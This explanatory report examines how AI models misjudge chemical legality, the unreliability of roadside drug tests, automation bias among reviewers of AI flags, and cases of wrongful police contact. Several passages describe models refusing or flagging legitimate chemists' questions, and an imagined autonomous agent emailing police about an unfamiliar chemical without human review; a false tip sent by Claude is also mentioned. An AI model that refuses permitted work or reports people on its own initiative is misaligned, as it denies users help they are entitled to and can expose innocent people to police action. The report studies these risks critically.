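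Models trained for chemistry generally do much better. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes one that scored between about 55% and nearly 100% on five measures of name conversion, and the *LLMs4All* review cites accuracies of 98% to 99% for a model that only turns SMILES into systematic names. The newest general-purpose models may also do better than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In any case, an agent that can run chemistry software doesn't need to do the conversion itself.

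These scores may not matter much for false reports about everyday chemicals. A model can know that acetone is legal without being able to draw its structure, because it has read about acetone thousands of times. Hu and colleagues found that reasoning models answered about 90% of simple questions about chemical properties correctly, and concluded that a model can usually recall the relevant facts once it has recognized the compound. The danger should be greatest for rare compounds, unfamiliar names and bare SMILES strings, where a model has to work out the structure before it can recall anything. A typical reviewer would also be least able to spot a mistake in these cases.

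None of these tests measures whether a model can tell if a substance is legal. A model could name every molecule correctly and still get the inhaler's exemption or the new date for hemp wrong. A test of legal status would need questions about salts, isomers and exempt products, each specifying a place and a date. It would also need many legal substances that look or sound like illegal ones, and real questions from working chemists, to measure how often a model refuses to answer or flags the user.

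Even a model that scores well could be wrong about most of the questions it flags, because legal chemistry questions must far outnumber criminal ones on any general-purpose chatbot.

### Chemical queries and the police

AI companies seem to deal with most worrying chemical questions themselves. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2026. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that OpenAI had banned the accounts of users who sought information about biological weapons and poisons, but had not notified the police in those cases. Users had sent similar requests about biological threats to Claude, Gemini and Grok. The companies generally relied on internal reviews, account restrictions and other safeguards. US law does not require them to report most such requests.

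The investigation covered weapons and poisons, not controlled drugs, but it suggests that companies would be slow to report someone over a drug question alone, since a request about poison usually points to a more serious harm. A question about a hemp gummy or a solvent would rarely meet OpenAI's referral standard, and none of Anthropic's known referrals involves drugs.

A wrongly suspected chemist is therefore much more likely to be refused an answer or lose an account than to be contacted by the police. OpenAI has set up controlled access with fewer automated restrictions for approved researchers and organizations, which suggests that the ordinary safeguards get in the way of some legitimate work. This access helps a university laboratory more than a student, a small soap maker or a retired chemist with a home workshop, who may have no institution to vouch for them.

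There is no known case of an AI model's mistake about a chemical leading to police contact, so the risk remains an inference, although a person who gets a police visit may never learn why. The autonomous route is easier to imagine, because an agent sorting a company's purchase orders could misjudge the legal status of an unfamiliar chemical and email the authorities without anyone reviewing the message. The police might then test the substance on the spot, and quick field tests have led to wrongful arrests.

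### Looking the substance up

The most useful safeguard would be to stop relying on the model's memory. Before anyone acts on a suspicion about a chemical, software could look it up in a chemical database, then check the current schedules and lists of exempt products that apply where the person lives. A reviewer would see the entry, with its date, next to the model's claim.

Looking up a chemical by its registry number is more reliable than looking it up by name. The Chemical Abstracts Service gives each substance its own CAS number, and different mirror-image forms and salts of a compound usually have different numbers. The abbreviation DMT, for example, can refer to a hallucinogen or to an ingredient in polyester, and the two have different CAS numbers.

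The last digit of a CAS number is a check on the others. For caffeine, 58-08-2, software multiplies the digits before the final 2, from right to left, by 1, 2, 3 and 4, and adds the results: 8 + 0 + 24 + 20 = 52. The last digit of the total matches the last digit of the CAS number. A number that a model made up at random would fail this test about nine times in ten. The test can't catch a genuine number that belongs to a different substance, so the software also has to compare the name and structure in the database with what the user wrote.

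A lookup would catch many of the errors described above. It would find the Vicks inhaler among the excluded products and distinguish dextromethorphan from levomethorphan. It would also have shown the new December date for hemp, if someone had updated the database after September 2. A lookup takes little time or money, and unlike a second opinion from another language model, it doesn't depend on what either model read in training.

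A person may have a scheduled substance legally, under a prescription or a research registration. A substance that isn't in the schedules may still be illegal, because DEA does not claim that its lists are complete and the analogue rule covers substances that are on no list. Looking up a label in a database also doesn't show whether the bottle contains what the label describes.

The DEA advises anyone who wants to be sure that a compound is not a scheduled substance to write to its Drug and Chemical Evaluation Section in Springfield, Virginia, for an official determination. The determination could establish whether an obscure compound is scheduled, but not what the person who asked a chatbot about it meant to do.

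## Roadside drug tests: what happens when police act on a first chemical result

Police often test a suspicious powder or pill on the spot with a small plastic pouch of chemicals. These kits cost as little as $2 and give a result within minutes. The best-documented arrests over misidentified chemicals followed wrong results from these kits.

### What the color change means

The officer puts a sample into the pouch, breaks a glass vial of reagent inside it and watches for a color change. One common cocaine test uses cobalt thiocyanate, a pink liquid that turns blue on contact with cocaine. It also turns blue with more than 80 other compounds, including methadone, some acne medicines and several household cleaners, according to *Busted*, a 2016 ProPublica investigation.

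The kits react to chemical groups, small clusters of atoms that an illegal drug can share with many legal substances. A positive result is therefore only a *presumptive identification*, a quick first sign that a substance may be illegal, and a laboratory still has to confirm it. Ciaramella (2026) explains in *Police Drug Tests Are Notoriously Unreliable* that the kits are better at ruling a drug out than at identifying one. A laboratory separates the sample into its compounds, breaks them into fragments, and identifies each one by the pattern of its fragments.

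Officers can also misuse or misread a kit. Cold slows the color change, heat can prevent it, and flashing police lights make shades hard to tell apart. In the first seven months of 2014, sheriff's deputies in Hillsborough County, Florida, recorded 15 false positives for methamphetamine because they misunderstood which colors counted as positive.

Running several kits on the same sample also raises the chance of a false positive. In May 2024, deputies in Greenwood County, South Carolina, found crumbly blue tablets in the luggage of a driver named Bryan Getchius. He told them they were dicyclomine, a stomach medicine. One deputy asked a colleague for every kind of drug test kit they had, and the results pointed first to oxycodone and later to fentanyl. Suppose each kit has a 5% chance of reacting to a harmless pill, independently of the others. Six kits would then give at least one false positive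 about 26% of the time.

Police can sometimes expose a false positive with a simple, inexpensive check. In Georgia, an 18-year-old soldier spent two days in jail after his melatonin tablets tested positive for fentanyl. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *False Positive* reports that the police chief then bought the same brand at the local Walmart and tested it. Those tablets also tested positive, and he had the charges dropped.

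### What the Quattrone Center estimated

*Guilty until Proven Innocent* (Miller, Heaton and Sturges, 2023) gave the first national estimate of how often drug arrests involve a field test. The researchers, from the Quattrone Center, a criminal-justice research group at the University of Pennsylvania, asked police departments in the largest cities and towns of each state what share of their drug arrests involved one. Of the 93 departments that replied, 82 gave complete answers. The researchers excluded 13 that used more advanced electronic devices. The average share among the remaining 69 was 49.9%, counting departments that used no tests as zero.

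The researchers used FBI and census data to estimate that police make 1.55 million drug arrests in a typical year. Multiplying that by the share that involve a color test, about half, gives about 773,000 arrests a year.

The field tests' error rate was harder to estimate, because police hold the test records, laboratories hold the confirmations, and hardly anyone combines them. As a substitute, the researchers used the share of all suspected drugs sent to laboratories that contained no controlled substance. They found seven estimates, ranging from 1.3% in Wyoming to 6.6% in Virginia, with an average of 3.7%. Applying that average to 773,000 arrests gives about 28,800 wrongful arrests a year, the source of the widely quoted figure of 30,000.

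The equally well-known range of 15% to 38% played no part in that calculation. It comes from individual places, and other local figures vary even more:

| Where | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Savannah, Georgia | 15.4% | 6 of 39 positive field tests in a police audit, which the laboratory found negative |
| Massachusetts prisons, 21 months | 32% | Positive tests for synthetic cannabinoids that the laboratory did not confirm |
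| Massachusetts prisons, one year | 38% | The prison department's own count of false positives |
| Florida | 21% | Evidence listed by police as methamphetamine that was something else; half of it was no illegal drug at all |
| Some New York City correctional settings | 79% to 91% | Error rates found by the city's Department of Investigation |

The Florida row comes from ProPublica and the New York row from Yan (2026), *These common drug tests lead to tens of thousands of wrongful arrests*. Yan also writes that the Pennsylvania researchers believe the national error rate is 15% to 38%, but Miller and colleagues say the true rate is unknown. If 15% to 38% of the 773,000 arrests were wrongful, that would be 116,000 to 294,000 wrongful arrests a year, four to ten times the estimate by Miller and colleagues.

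The Savannah and Massachusetts figures give the share of positive results that were wrong, which depends on how many of the tested items contained drugs. Guards who test ordinary mail should therefore find that more of their positives are wrong than officers who test powder in small bags, even with identical kits. Nobody knows how the Savannah police chose their cases, and they may have picked ones they already doubted.

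The true error rate could be higher or lower than 3.7%. That figure includes samples that no officer had field-tested, which may be less likely to contain drugs than samples that tested positive. But laboratories never test many of the samples from cases that end early, and if those cases are weaker, the true error rate is higher.

The 30,000 figure is also better read as a count of arrests in which a test wrongly implicated someone than as arrests that a test caused. Miller and colleagues write that 773,000 people a year are arrested "based on" field tests, but they asked departments only how often a test was used. Of the departments that use the tests, 60% said officers usually run them after the arrest or citation and before charges, and only 24% said officers usually run them before the arrest or citation. In many cases, then, the officer had already decided to make the arrest, and a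 false positive would have led to a charge or a longer stay in jail.

The Roadside Drug Test Innocence Alliance, whose founder campaigns against reliance on the kits, funded part of the research with a gift. But the method is open enough for readers to substitute their own numbers, and even a 1% error rate would affect about 7,700 people a year.

### From a blue liquid to a guilty plea

Courts in nearly every US jurisdiction refuse to accept field tests as evidence at trial, but most drug cases end in a plea bargain before trial. Of the 18 prosecutors' offices that Miller and colleagues surveyed, 16 let people plead guilty to drug possession before a laboratory had tested the substance. In a 2019 federal survey that they cite, 46% of laboratories said they do not analyze a sample once the defendant has pleaded guilty, so a false positive can lead to a conviction without any chemist examining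 the evidence.

Houston's crime laboratory, in Harris County, Texas, had a policy of testing drug evidence even after a defendant pleaded guilty, but some samples waited years because of a backlog.

In August 2010, Houston police stopped a car belonging to Amy Albritton, an apartment manager from Louisiana. An officer dropped part of a white crumb from the floor into a vial of cobalt thiocyanate and told her she was "busted". Albritton recalls telling her court-appointed lawyer that she was innocent. He told her she faced up to two years in prison, or 45 days in the county jail if she pleaded guilty. She took the deal within 48 hours of her arrest and served 21 days. She lost her job and the apartment that came with it, and her criminal record kept her from finding similar work.

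In February 2011, a chemist found that the crumb was not a drug. It may have been food. The laboratory had been emailing such results to the district attorney's office for years, but it is unclear whether anyone there had followed up. In early 2014, a reporter's question led a prosecutor, Inger Chandler, to check the inbox, where she found hundreds of notices. The office wrote to Albritton that July but used an old address. She learned the result from ProPublica's reporters in 2015, about four and a half years after the test, and an appeals court overturned her conviction in June 2016.

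ProPublica examined 212 Houston cases like hers. Every defendant had pleaded guilty, and 93% went to jail or prison. Half had pleaded within four days of arrest, compared with a median of 22 days for defendants who did have drugs but whose field test had shown the wrong drug or whose recorded weight was wrong. One possible reason the innocent defendants apparently pleaded guilty sooner is that most of their cases involved less than a gram, and prosecutors may make quicker and more lenient offers over such small amounts.

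The National Registry of Exonerations' *Exonerations in 2016* says some of these defendants likely pleaded guilty because they believed they had illegal drugs, and 162 of the 212 had a history of drug offenses. But it describes jail as the more common reason. Someone who can't pay bail may have to wait months in jail for a trial, while a guilty plea can bring release within days or weeks.

Other evidence from the same county supports this. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2016) examined hundreds of thousands of misdemeanor cases there and found that detained defendants were 25% more likely to plead guilty than similar defendants who had been released. A second analysis used the timing of arrests, which affects how easily people can get bail money for reasons unrelated to guilt, and produced very similar results. Detention therefore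 probably causes some of the pleas. The size of the effect may differ in the Houston drug cases, because many of those were felonies and the study covered misdemeanors of all kinds.

By the end of 2016, Harris County had exonerated 140 people in drug cases, and 94 of those cases had started with a field test. In the others, officers had misidentified a substance by sight, for example by mistaking a white powder for cocaine. The yearly number of drug exonerations fell from 48 in 2016 to 10 in 2017 as the county worked through its backlog, according to The Texas Tribune's *Fewer exonerations in Texas' Harris County drove national rate lower too* (2018). The county's totals are high more because it was willing to retest old evidence than because its policing was unusually bad. After reading about the Houston cases, prosecutors in Multnomah County, Oregon, checked their own guilty pleas and found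 five wrongful convictions.

### Requiring confirmation sooner

Harris County's district attorney responded in 2015 by banning plea deals in drug-possession cases until the laboratory had reported its results. Dismissals rose by 31%, mainly because the laboratory cleared people. But defendants typically waited three weeks to see a judge, long enough to lose a job. The office later allowed earlier pleas if they added no jail time.

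In July 2017 the Houston police and the county sheriff stopped all field testing of drugs. They did so to protect officers from fentanyl, as ABC13's *Citing safety concerns, HPD and HCSO end narcotics testing in the field* (2017) reported, and not because of the wrongful convictions. In the Quattrone survey, 12 of 15 departments that had recently given up the kits also cited fentanyl, and none cited false positives.

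Colorado went further in March 2026 with a law that news reports described as the first of its kind. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1020* (2026), an officer who has used a color test may not arrest someone solely for low-level drug possession and must issue a court summons instead. Before accepting a guilty plea to possession, the judge must warn the defendant that the tests can give false positives and that the defendant may request a laboratory test. The judge must also tell the defendant that the tests have "known error rates", although the research doesn't support the claim that these rates are known.

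The law still allows arrests for drug dealing, so it would not have helped someone like Getchius, whom the deputies accused of trafficking. It would have helped the woman whose case inspired it only a little. Holly Bennett was recovering from surgery in a Colorado hospital in 2022 when an officer ticketed her for cocaine possession. Her purse had contained crumbled tablets of her prescribed Ritalin. She was given a summons instead of being arrested, but she still spent 15 months fighting the charge because the state laboratory was so busy that it tested samples only in cases set for trial. Under the law, a judge would have told her that she could ask for a test, but she could still have waited months for the result.

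The Wilson Center describes a pilot project proposed in North Carolina to address the delay. A suspect with a positive roadside test could choose to have a second test at a nearby police station before being booked. The station would use a portable electronic device, much as stations use more accurate breath tests for drunk drivers. These devices cost between $24,000 and $80,000, according to Yan, though federally funded research found that their long-term costs are comparable to those of disposable kits.

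The bill is weaker than that description. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Equipping Law Enf. for Better Drug Detection* (2026) would provide $1.75 million to give some police agencies portable devices and study the results. It does not require a second test before booking or change the standard for arrest. The devices would have to keep a digital record of each test and report "no match" when a sample resembles nothing in their library. The UNC School of Government lists no step after the bill was referred to a House committee on May 5, 2026. A stronger bill from April 2025, LegiPlex's *North Carolina House Bill H868* (2025), would have prevented color tests from being the sole basis for an arrest or conviction, but it also went to a committee, with no later action listed.

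### How far the comparison with an AI model goes

The history of field tests supports a warning about AI models only if the two are alike in the ways that caused the harm. The comparison depends on four premises, some of which have stronger evidence than others.

**A first result can come from a feature that an illegal drug shares with a legal product.** A reagent reacts to a group of atoms found in both cocaine and a household cleaner, and a blocklist can react to "DMT", the abbreviation for both a hallucinogen and a raw material for polyester. A language model can do better than either because it can use the rest of the conversation. But its mistakes are less predictable, and they can't be reproduced the way a second kit from the same box reproduced the false result for melatonin.

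**People treat the first result as fact.** The kits' own instructions say that a laboratory must confirm every result, yet officers, prosecutors and defense lawyers have all relied on unconfirmed results. It is plausible but unproven that people would treat an AI model's report the same way, and a similar disclaimer might do equally little to prevent it. But officers may be more skeptical of an email from software than of a test in which they see the liquid turn blue.

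**Confirmation comes late or not at all.** This premise also applies well to AI reports. Houston's prosecutors had proof of their mistakes in an inbox for years, and other counties never ran confirmatory tests. AI companies likewise do not publish how many of their referrals police found to be mistaken.

**Police can act on the result alone.** An officer runs a field test on a sample just taken from someone's car or pocket, and police treat a positive result as sufficient grounds for arrest. The comparison with chatbots mostly fails here, because a chatbot has only words or a picture. Someone who asks about a drug may not have any, so the police would usually need further evidence, such as the substance itself.

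That extra step protects people, but the police may carry it out with a color test. Suppose an AI model's report about a drug has a 1% chance of being right, and a test kit detects the drug 95% of the time but also reacts to 10% of legal substances. A positive test on one bottle would raise the chance that the report is right to only about 9%. The chance would be even lower if officers tested a hobbyist's cleaners and solvents one after another until something changed color.

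A physical sample can also clear an innocent person. Getchius spent 15 days in jail and seven months under house arrest, but in October 2025 the state laboratory confirmed that his pills were dicyclomine. Reason's *He Was Arrested Over Bogus Drug Tests. Now He's Suing* (2026) reports that he has since sued the county and the deputies. If a model wrongly accuses someone of having a drug, there may be nothing to send to a laboratory. And if the model is wrong about the law, a laboratory test won't correct the mistake. A laboratory could confirm that a nasal inhaler contains levmetamfetamine, but someone would still have to know that federal rules exclude that product.

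## Human review and the handover to police

A laboratory can correct a wrong color test because a chemist retests the powder with a better method. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot conversation is an employee reading it before the company contacts the police. These reviewers probably stop many false positives, but how many depends largely on what they can see besides the flagged text.

A reviewer can gather new evidence, for example by reading the user's earlier conversations or checking whether a threatened school exists. Or they can look only at the flagged passage and the software's score, and decide whether to agree. A reviewer who does only this can still catch an obvious misreading, such as a joke the software classified as serious. But they have no other evidence, and a second reviewer who sees the same material may repeat the first one's mistake.

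### Automation bias

Reviewers may also trust the software too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. This bias can lead someone to act on a wrong alert, or to overlook a danger because no alert came.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured how often people act on wrong advice. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

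In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to check the algorithm's advice. Members of the public still switched to a wrong answer it suggested in 9.0% of trials, and cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages include trials in which the algorithm was right and this mistake was impossible. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the public switched to it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

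Training may explain the gap, since cadets study both AI and military decision-making. The experiment can't prove this, because cadets differ from the public in other ways and took the test three years after the public did. Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for an algorithm than for a human analyst. If police officers behave similarly, they may defer to a report from a company's staff about as readily as to one from its software.

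The design of the reviewer's task matters too. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect, but participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they marked. A company might therefore get more false referrals if its staff must write a justification to dismiss an AI's flag but can escalate it with a click.

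Professional reviewers may do better than volunteers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Radiologists were an exception in an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

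The first ten suggestions in that experiment were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. The employee who first reads flagged chats probably has the opposite experience, because most flags are false. The police see only the chats that the company's staff decide to report. If those reports usually prove right, officers will have more reason to trust the next one, so automation bias could be stronger among police than among the company's reviewers.

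### A bag of chips in Baltimore County

On October 20, 2025, reviewers in Baltimore County, Maryland, dismissed a false gun alert, but armed police came anyway. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera footage for firearms. School safety staff are supposed to validate or cancel each alert and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and others also receive the alerts, but only for their information.

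Taki Allen, 16, had been eating Doritos and was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives most of the times below. The confidence rating and the time of dispatch come from the students' lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

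- **Shortly before 7:04 p.m.** The software flagged Allen with a 90% confidence rating. Omnilert's own staff looked at an image and approved the alert.
- **7:04.** The alert went out for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06.** Two school safety officials and a police sergeant reviewed the alert and canceled it.
- **7:17.** The principal contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- **7:21.** The police sent officers.
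- **7:23.** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Allen said in WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* that about eight police cars pulled up and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. According to the lawsuit, officers handcuffed and searched all four teenagers. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that officers detained all four but searched only one. The officers found no gun.

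Omnilert said at the time that the image closely resembled a gun and that its system had "operated as designed". The superintendent similarly defended the software and told CBS News that "humans have to verify" what it flags. When the police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that it looked like a gun. Maryland's inspector general for education later concluded that the software had reacted to the position and movement of his hand, not to the bag.

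The inspector general also found that fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts had required a call to the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. A system with so many false alarms depends on people to dismiss nearly all of them, and the reviewers at Kenwood dismissed the alert there within about two minutes. Making the software less sensitive would risk missing more guns, and it had already failed to detect a hidden one before a deadly school shooting in Nashville that January.

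The alert had gone to 15 people, ten of them in the police department, and all 15 received an automatic notice that the reviewers had canceled it. The principal told investigators that she did not see the notice in time. She had opened a link in a text message, watched the video on her phone and zoomed in, which the investigators found could make someone miss the cancellation text. She noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

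The students' lawyer gives a harsher account in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, saying that the principal overrode the cancellation. That would mean she knew about the cancellation, but the inspector general did not find that she did. The students filed the lawsuit on November 17, 2026. Omnilert responded by apologizing and saying that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". No court has ruled on the lawsuit.

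The failure was in the handover. The reviewers had closed the alert in Omnilert's system, but the principal messaged the school's officer and the officer called the precinct outside that system. Nobody involved in those contacts checked whether the alert was still active. A police sergeant had helped cancel it, so someone in the department already knew there was no gun.

Another of the students' lawyers told Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, that people had let AI "substitute for their judgment". That describes the approval by Omnilert's staff better than it describes the police response, because by 7:21 people had already withdrawn the software's alert and the officers were acting on a colleague's call.

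The inspector general recommended twice-yearly training, a review of how many people receive alerts, and use of the Omnilert app instead of text messages. These measures should help, but they all rely on someone noticing the cancellation. Requiring the dispatcher to check an alert's current status before sending anyone would be more dependable.

### How a suspicion turns into a fact

The claim about Allen became more certain as it passed from person to person, although nobody had found a gun. It began as a 90% rating, and Omnilert described it as "verified" after its staff approved the image. *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, UA.News' retelling of an Ars Technica article, reports that the principal said in a message that the object "might not" be a weapon. Officers were then sent to find a person with a weapon.

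Each person had a sensible reason to pass the alert on, since missing a gun could get people killed. But the next person couldn't tell whether a colleague had believed the alert or had only been afraid to dismiss it.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person and gave them the verdict of a highly accurate face recognition system. Participants who saw only "match" or "no match", with no indication of the system's uncertainty, were as accurate as those who saw a similarity score, but they leaned more toward "match" and were overconfident about the difficult pairs.

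Caveats can get lost as an AI company's referral passes from software to a reviewer to the FBI, and then perhaps to a local force or another country. The officers who finally act on it may hear only that an AI company has reported a bomber. Anthropic's report about the man in South Korea went through two police organizations before officers reached his apartment.

### What nobody can see from a chat

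Even a careful reviewer who reads the whole conversation usually can't establish four basic facts.

| Question | What the company may have | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Who is typing? | A name, email address, phone number or payment card | Someone else may be using the account or the details |
| Where are they? | An internet address | It identifies a connection that several people may share, and a privacy service can hide the real location |
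| Do they have the means? | The user's own claims, or a photograph | People exaggerate, and a photograph may show someone else's gun |
| What happened outside the chat? | Only what the user mentions | A doctor's request or an earlier threat to the victim may appear nowhere in it |

Police can contact the wrong member of a household when several people share an account. Suppose a mother pays for an account and her teenage son uses it to type a threat against his school. The name and payment card on the account would lead police to her. Reading the account's history, normally a good way to gather new evidence, could make matters worse. If the father once asked about hunting rifles, a reviewer might combine his question with the son's threat and conclude that one person is both angry and armed.

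An internet address can also lead police to the wrong person. Police usually have to ask the internet provider which customer was using the address when the message was sent. Providers reassign addresses, so an error in the time or time zone can lead to a different customer. Even if the provider identifies the right customer, that person may run a café or rent out rooms, and someone else may have sent the message.

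Impersonation is harder to detect because the impersonator makes the evidence point to the victim. Someone with a stolen password or an unlocked phone can type a threat from another person's account, or open a new account in that person's name. A swatter who did this would have an advantage over one who phones the police, because the company's staff would make the report and police might find them more credible than an anonymous caller.

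The method would also be unreliable for the attacker, who couldn't know whether or when the company would report the threat. Anthropic took four days to report the San Francisco user. Reviewers could look for signs that a threat is fake, such as a new account whose first messages give a full name, a home address and a violent plan, since someone with a real plan has little reason to tell a chatbot all of that.

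### What a report should carry

A report can't answer questions that its author was unable to check, but it can make clear that they are still open. A sound report would include:

- the user's exact words and the model's replies, with enough of the conversation to show whether it was a story or a role-play;
- the time of each message, with the time zone, and the account and connection details;
- how the case came to light, and what the reviewer examined besides the flagged passage;
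- any evidence against the suspicion, and the innocent explanations that the reviewer considered;
- a plain list of what nobody checked, such as who was using the account or whether the user owns a gun;
- a reference number and a contact who can answer questions at any hour, so that the police can confirm the report still stands.

Some known referrals seem to have fallen short of this. The deputy in the Florida stalking case didn't have ChatGPT's replies, and Anthropic reportedly refused to show the San Francisco police the messages themselves. A company may withhold material to protect the user's privacy, but sending the full relevant exchange without unrelated chats would protect much of that privacy and still let an officer judge the words directly.

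It is less clear whether to include the software's score. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 people a suspect's face and three possible matches, all presumably innocent, with randomly assigned confidence scores. Participants thought the face with the highest score looked most like the suspect, although they didn't pick it significantly more often than the others.

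Biographical details had a stronger effect. In a second task, the researchers assigned a history of similar crimes to one of the three faces, again at random. Of the participants who picked someone, 51.2% chose that face. The two tasks used faces of different races, so race may account for some of the difference. Still, the result suggests a line such as "the user has come to our attention before" could influence an officer more than a number would.

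Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores until the examiner has recorded a decision and asking a second examiner to judge without knowing the first one's answer. Police could handle a referral the same way by reading the conversation before the company's assessment of it. This would take only a few minutes, though an officer who believes an attack is about to happen may not want to wait.

Stating doubts also carries a risk, because police may give less attention to a true report that lists everything the company doesn't know. But leaving the doubts out would make false reports more persuasive as well as true ones.

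### The load on police and the case for letting them check

Weak reports take up time even when nobody is arrested. The nearest published figures are for Gaggle, software that monitors students' schoolwork and messages. It sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts over ten months, according to an Associated Press analysis in Fortune (2025). School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 set off by homework.

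If police spent two hours on each of those 800 or so non-issues, the work would take one officer about 40 weeks. At that rate, OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in a quarter would take about 400 hours, spread over several countries. Company referrals about violence are therefore probably a small burden on police so far. Reports of suspected child abuse images are a much larger burden, and AI agents could add many more reports if they began contacting the police routinely.

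Officers who receive many weak reports can also start to ignore good ones. Police could filter the messages automatically, but the spam filter that stopped Claude's false tip in Philadelphia might also have stopped a tip from a real witness. Officers' skepticism doesn't necessarily protect the person reported either. One officer at Kenwood reportedly told the students that "AI is not the best", but only after the search.

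Companies can reply that police can check facts that reviewers can't. Officers can visit a threatened person, as they did in the Florida stalking case, or search a home, as they did in South Korea. They can also ask an internet provider for a customer's name or find out whether someone has bought a gun. On this view, a company that waits until it is certain will miss people whom the police could have stopped.

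This is a good reason to report some cases that remain uncertain, provided the police do little harm in checking them. A phone call or a records search may clear someone without them ever knowing they were suspected. At Kenwood, the officers handcuffed teenagers to check the alert, when a call to the sergeant who had canceled it would have settled the question. They arrived six minutes after the principal raised the alarm, which left little time for other checks.

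Under a standard of imminent danger, such as OpenAI's, companies report the cases that leave police the least time for discreet checks. Before calling, staff should therefore do quick checks themselves, such as confirming that a named school exists and reading the model's side of the conversation.

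## What a mistaken report does to a person, and what redress exists

A mistaken report can lead to anything from a few questions to months in jail. *Wrongful police contact* covers the whole range.

| Degree | What the police do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visit or questioning | Ask the person to explain | A detective questioned the Houston father about his son's medical photographs |
| Search | Examine a home, a phone or an online account | San Francisco police searched Mark's Google data without his knowledge |
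| Detention | Hold someone briefly | Officers handcuffed Taki Allen at gunpoint over a bag of chips |
| Arrest | Take someone into custody | Police held Kylese Perryman, 19, for five days over robberies he had nothing to do with |
| Charge | Prosecutors formally accuse the person | Bryan Getchius spent seven months under house arrest over stomach pills |

Only the two fathers' cases began with a technology company reporting its own user. No AI company publishes how many people reach each stage after a mistaken referral, so the examples show what can happen but not how often.

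The harm often continues after the police stop investigating. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023), Perryman needed several more months to have his record expunged after police dropped the charges. Both fathers permanently lost their Google accounts. The man in South Korea still faced possible charges after police searched his apartment, although The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* describes the case as closed.

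Death is the rarest and worst outcome, and it can happen as soon as police arrive. In December 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch at his front door after a hoax caller claimed that a killer was holding hostages there. No death is known to have followed a mistaken referral by an AI company, but a report of imminent violence gives officers the same reason to arrive armed and frightened.

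People in a mental health crisis are probably at greater risk, because they may write alarming things to a chatbot and then react badly when police arrive. Readers raised this concern when OpenAI disclosed its referrals. Al-Sibai notes that police had killed a man in such a crisis earlier in 2025, though not because of a referral.

The evidence on race comes mostly from facial recognition. A 2019 federal study cited by Minnesota Lawyer found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify African American men than white men. The disparity varied between programs, and the figure can't be applied to chatbots, which mostly deal with text.

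### Five months in jail: Angela Lipps

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody after a facial-recognition match. Her case concerns police use of AI. No company reported her, and nothing she typed was involved.

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighboring West Fargo ran the photo from one of the fake IDs through Clearview AI's software, which matched it to a picture of Lipps on social media. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that West Fargo police declined to seek charges because nothing else supported the match.

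Fargo's detectives went ahead, assuming that their colleagues had also submitted surveillance photos of the thief, as the police chief admits in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). A thief can put anyone's picture on a fake ID, so even a perfect match to the ID photo would only have identified the woman in it. An AI company's referral carries a similar risk if an impostor has opened the account in someone else's name.

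US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on July 14, 2025, while she was babysitting. She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail or an interview. North Dakota then held her on a $100,000 bond and eight felony charges until her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. Prosecutors dropped the charges on December 24, 163 days after her arrest. The false match may not explain all of that time. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations.

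Lipps sued the city and the lead detective for $10 million in September 2026. Her complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, alleges that the jails denied her medication and dentures, and that she lost her home, car and belongings while she was away. The city admits that its police had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition. But according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city denies breaking the law and says investigators also used other methods. No court has ruled. The police chief apologized for the damage to public trust but did not apologize to Lipps, because the investigation was still open.

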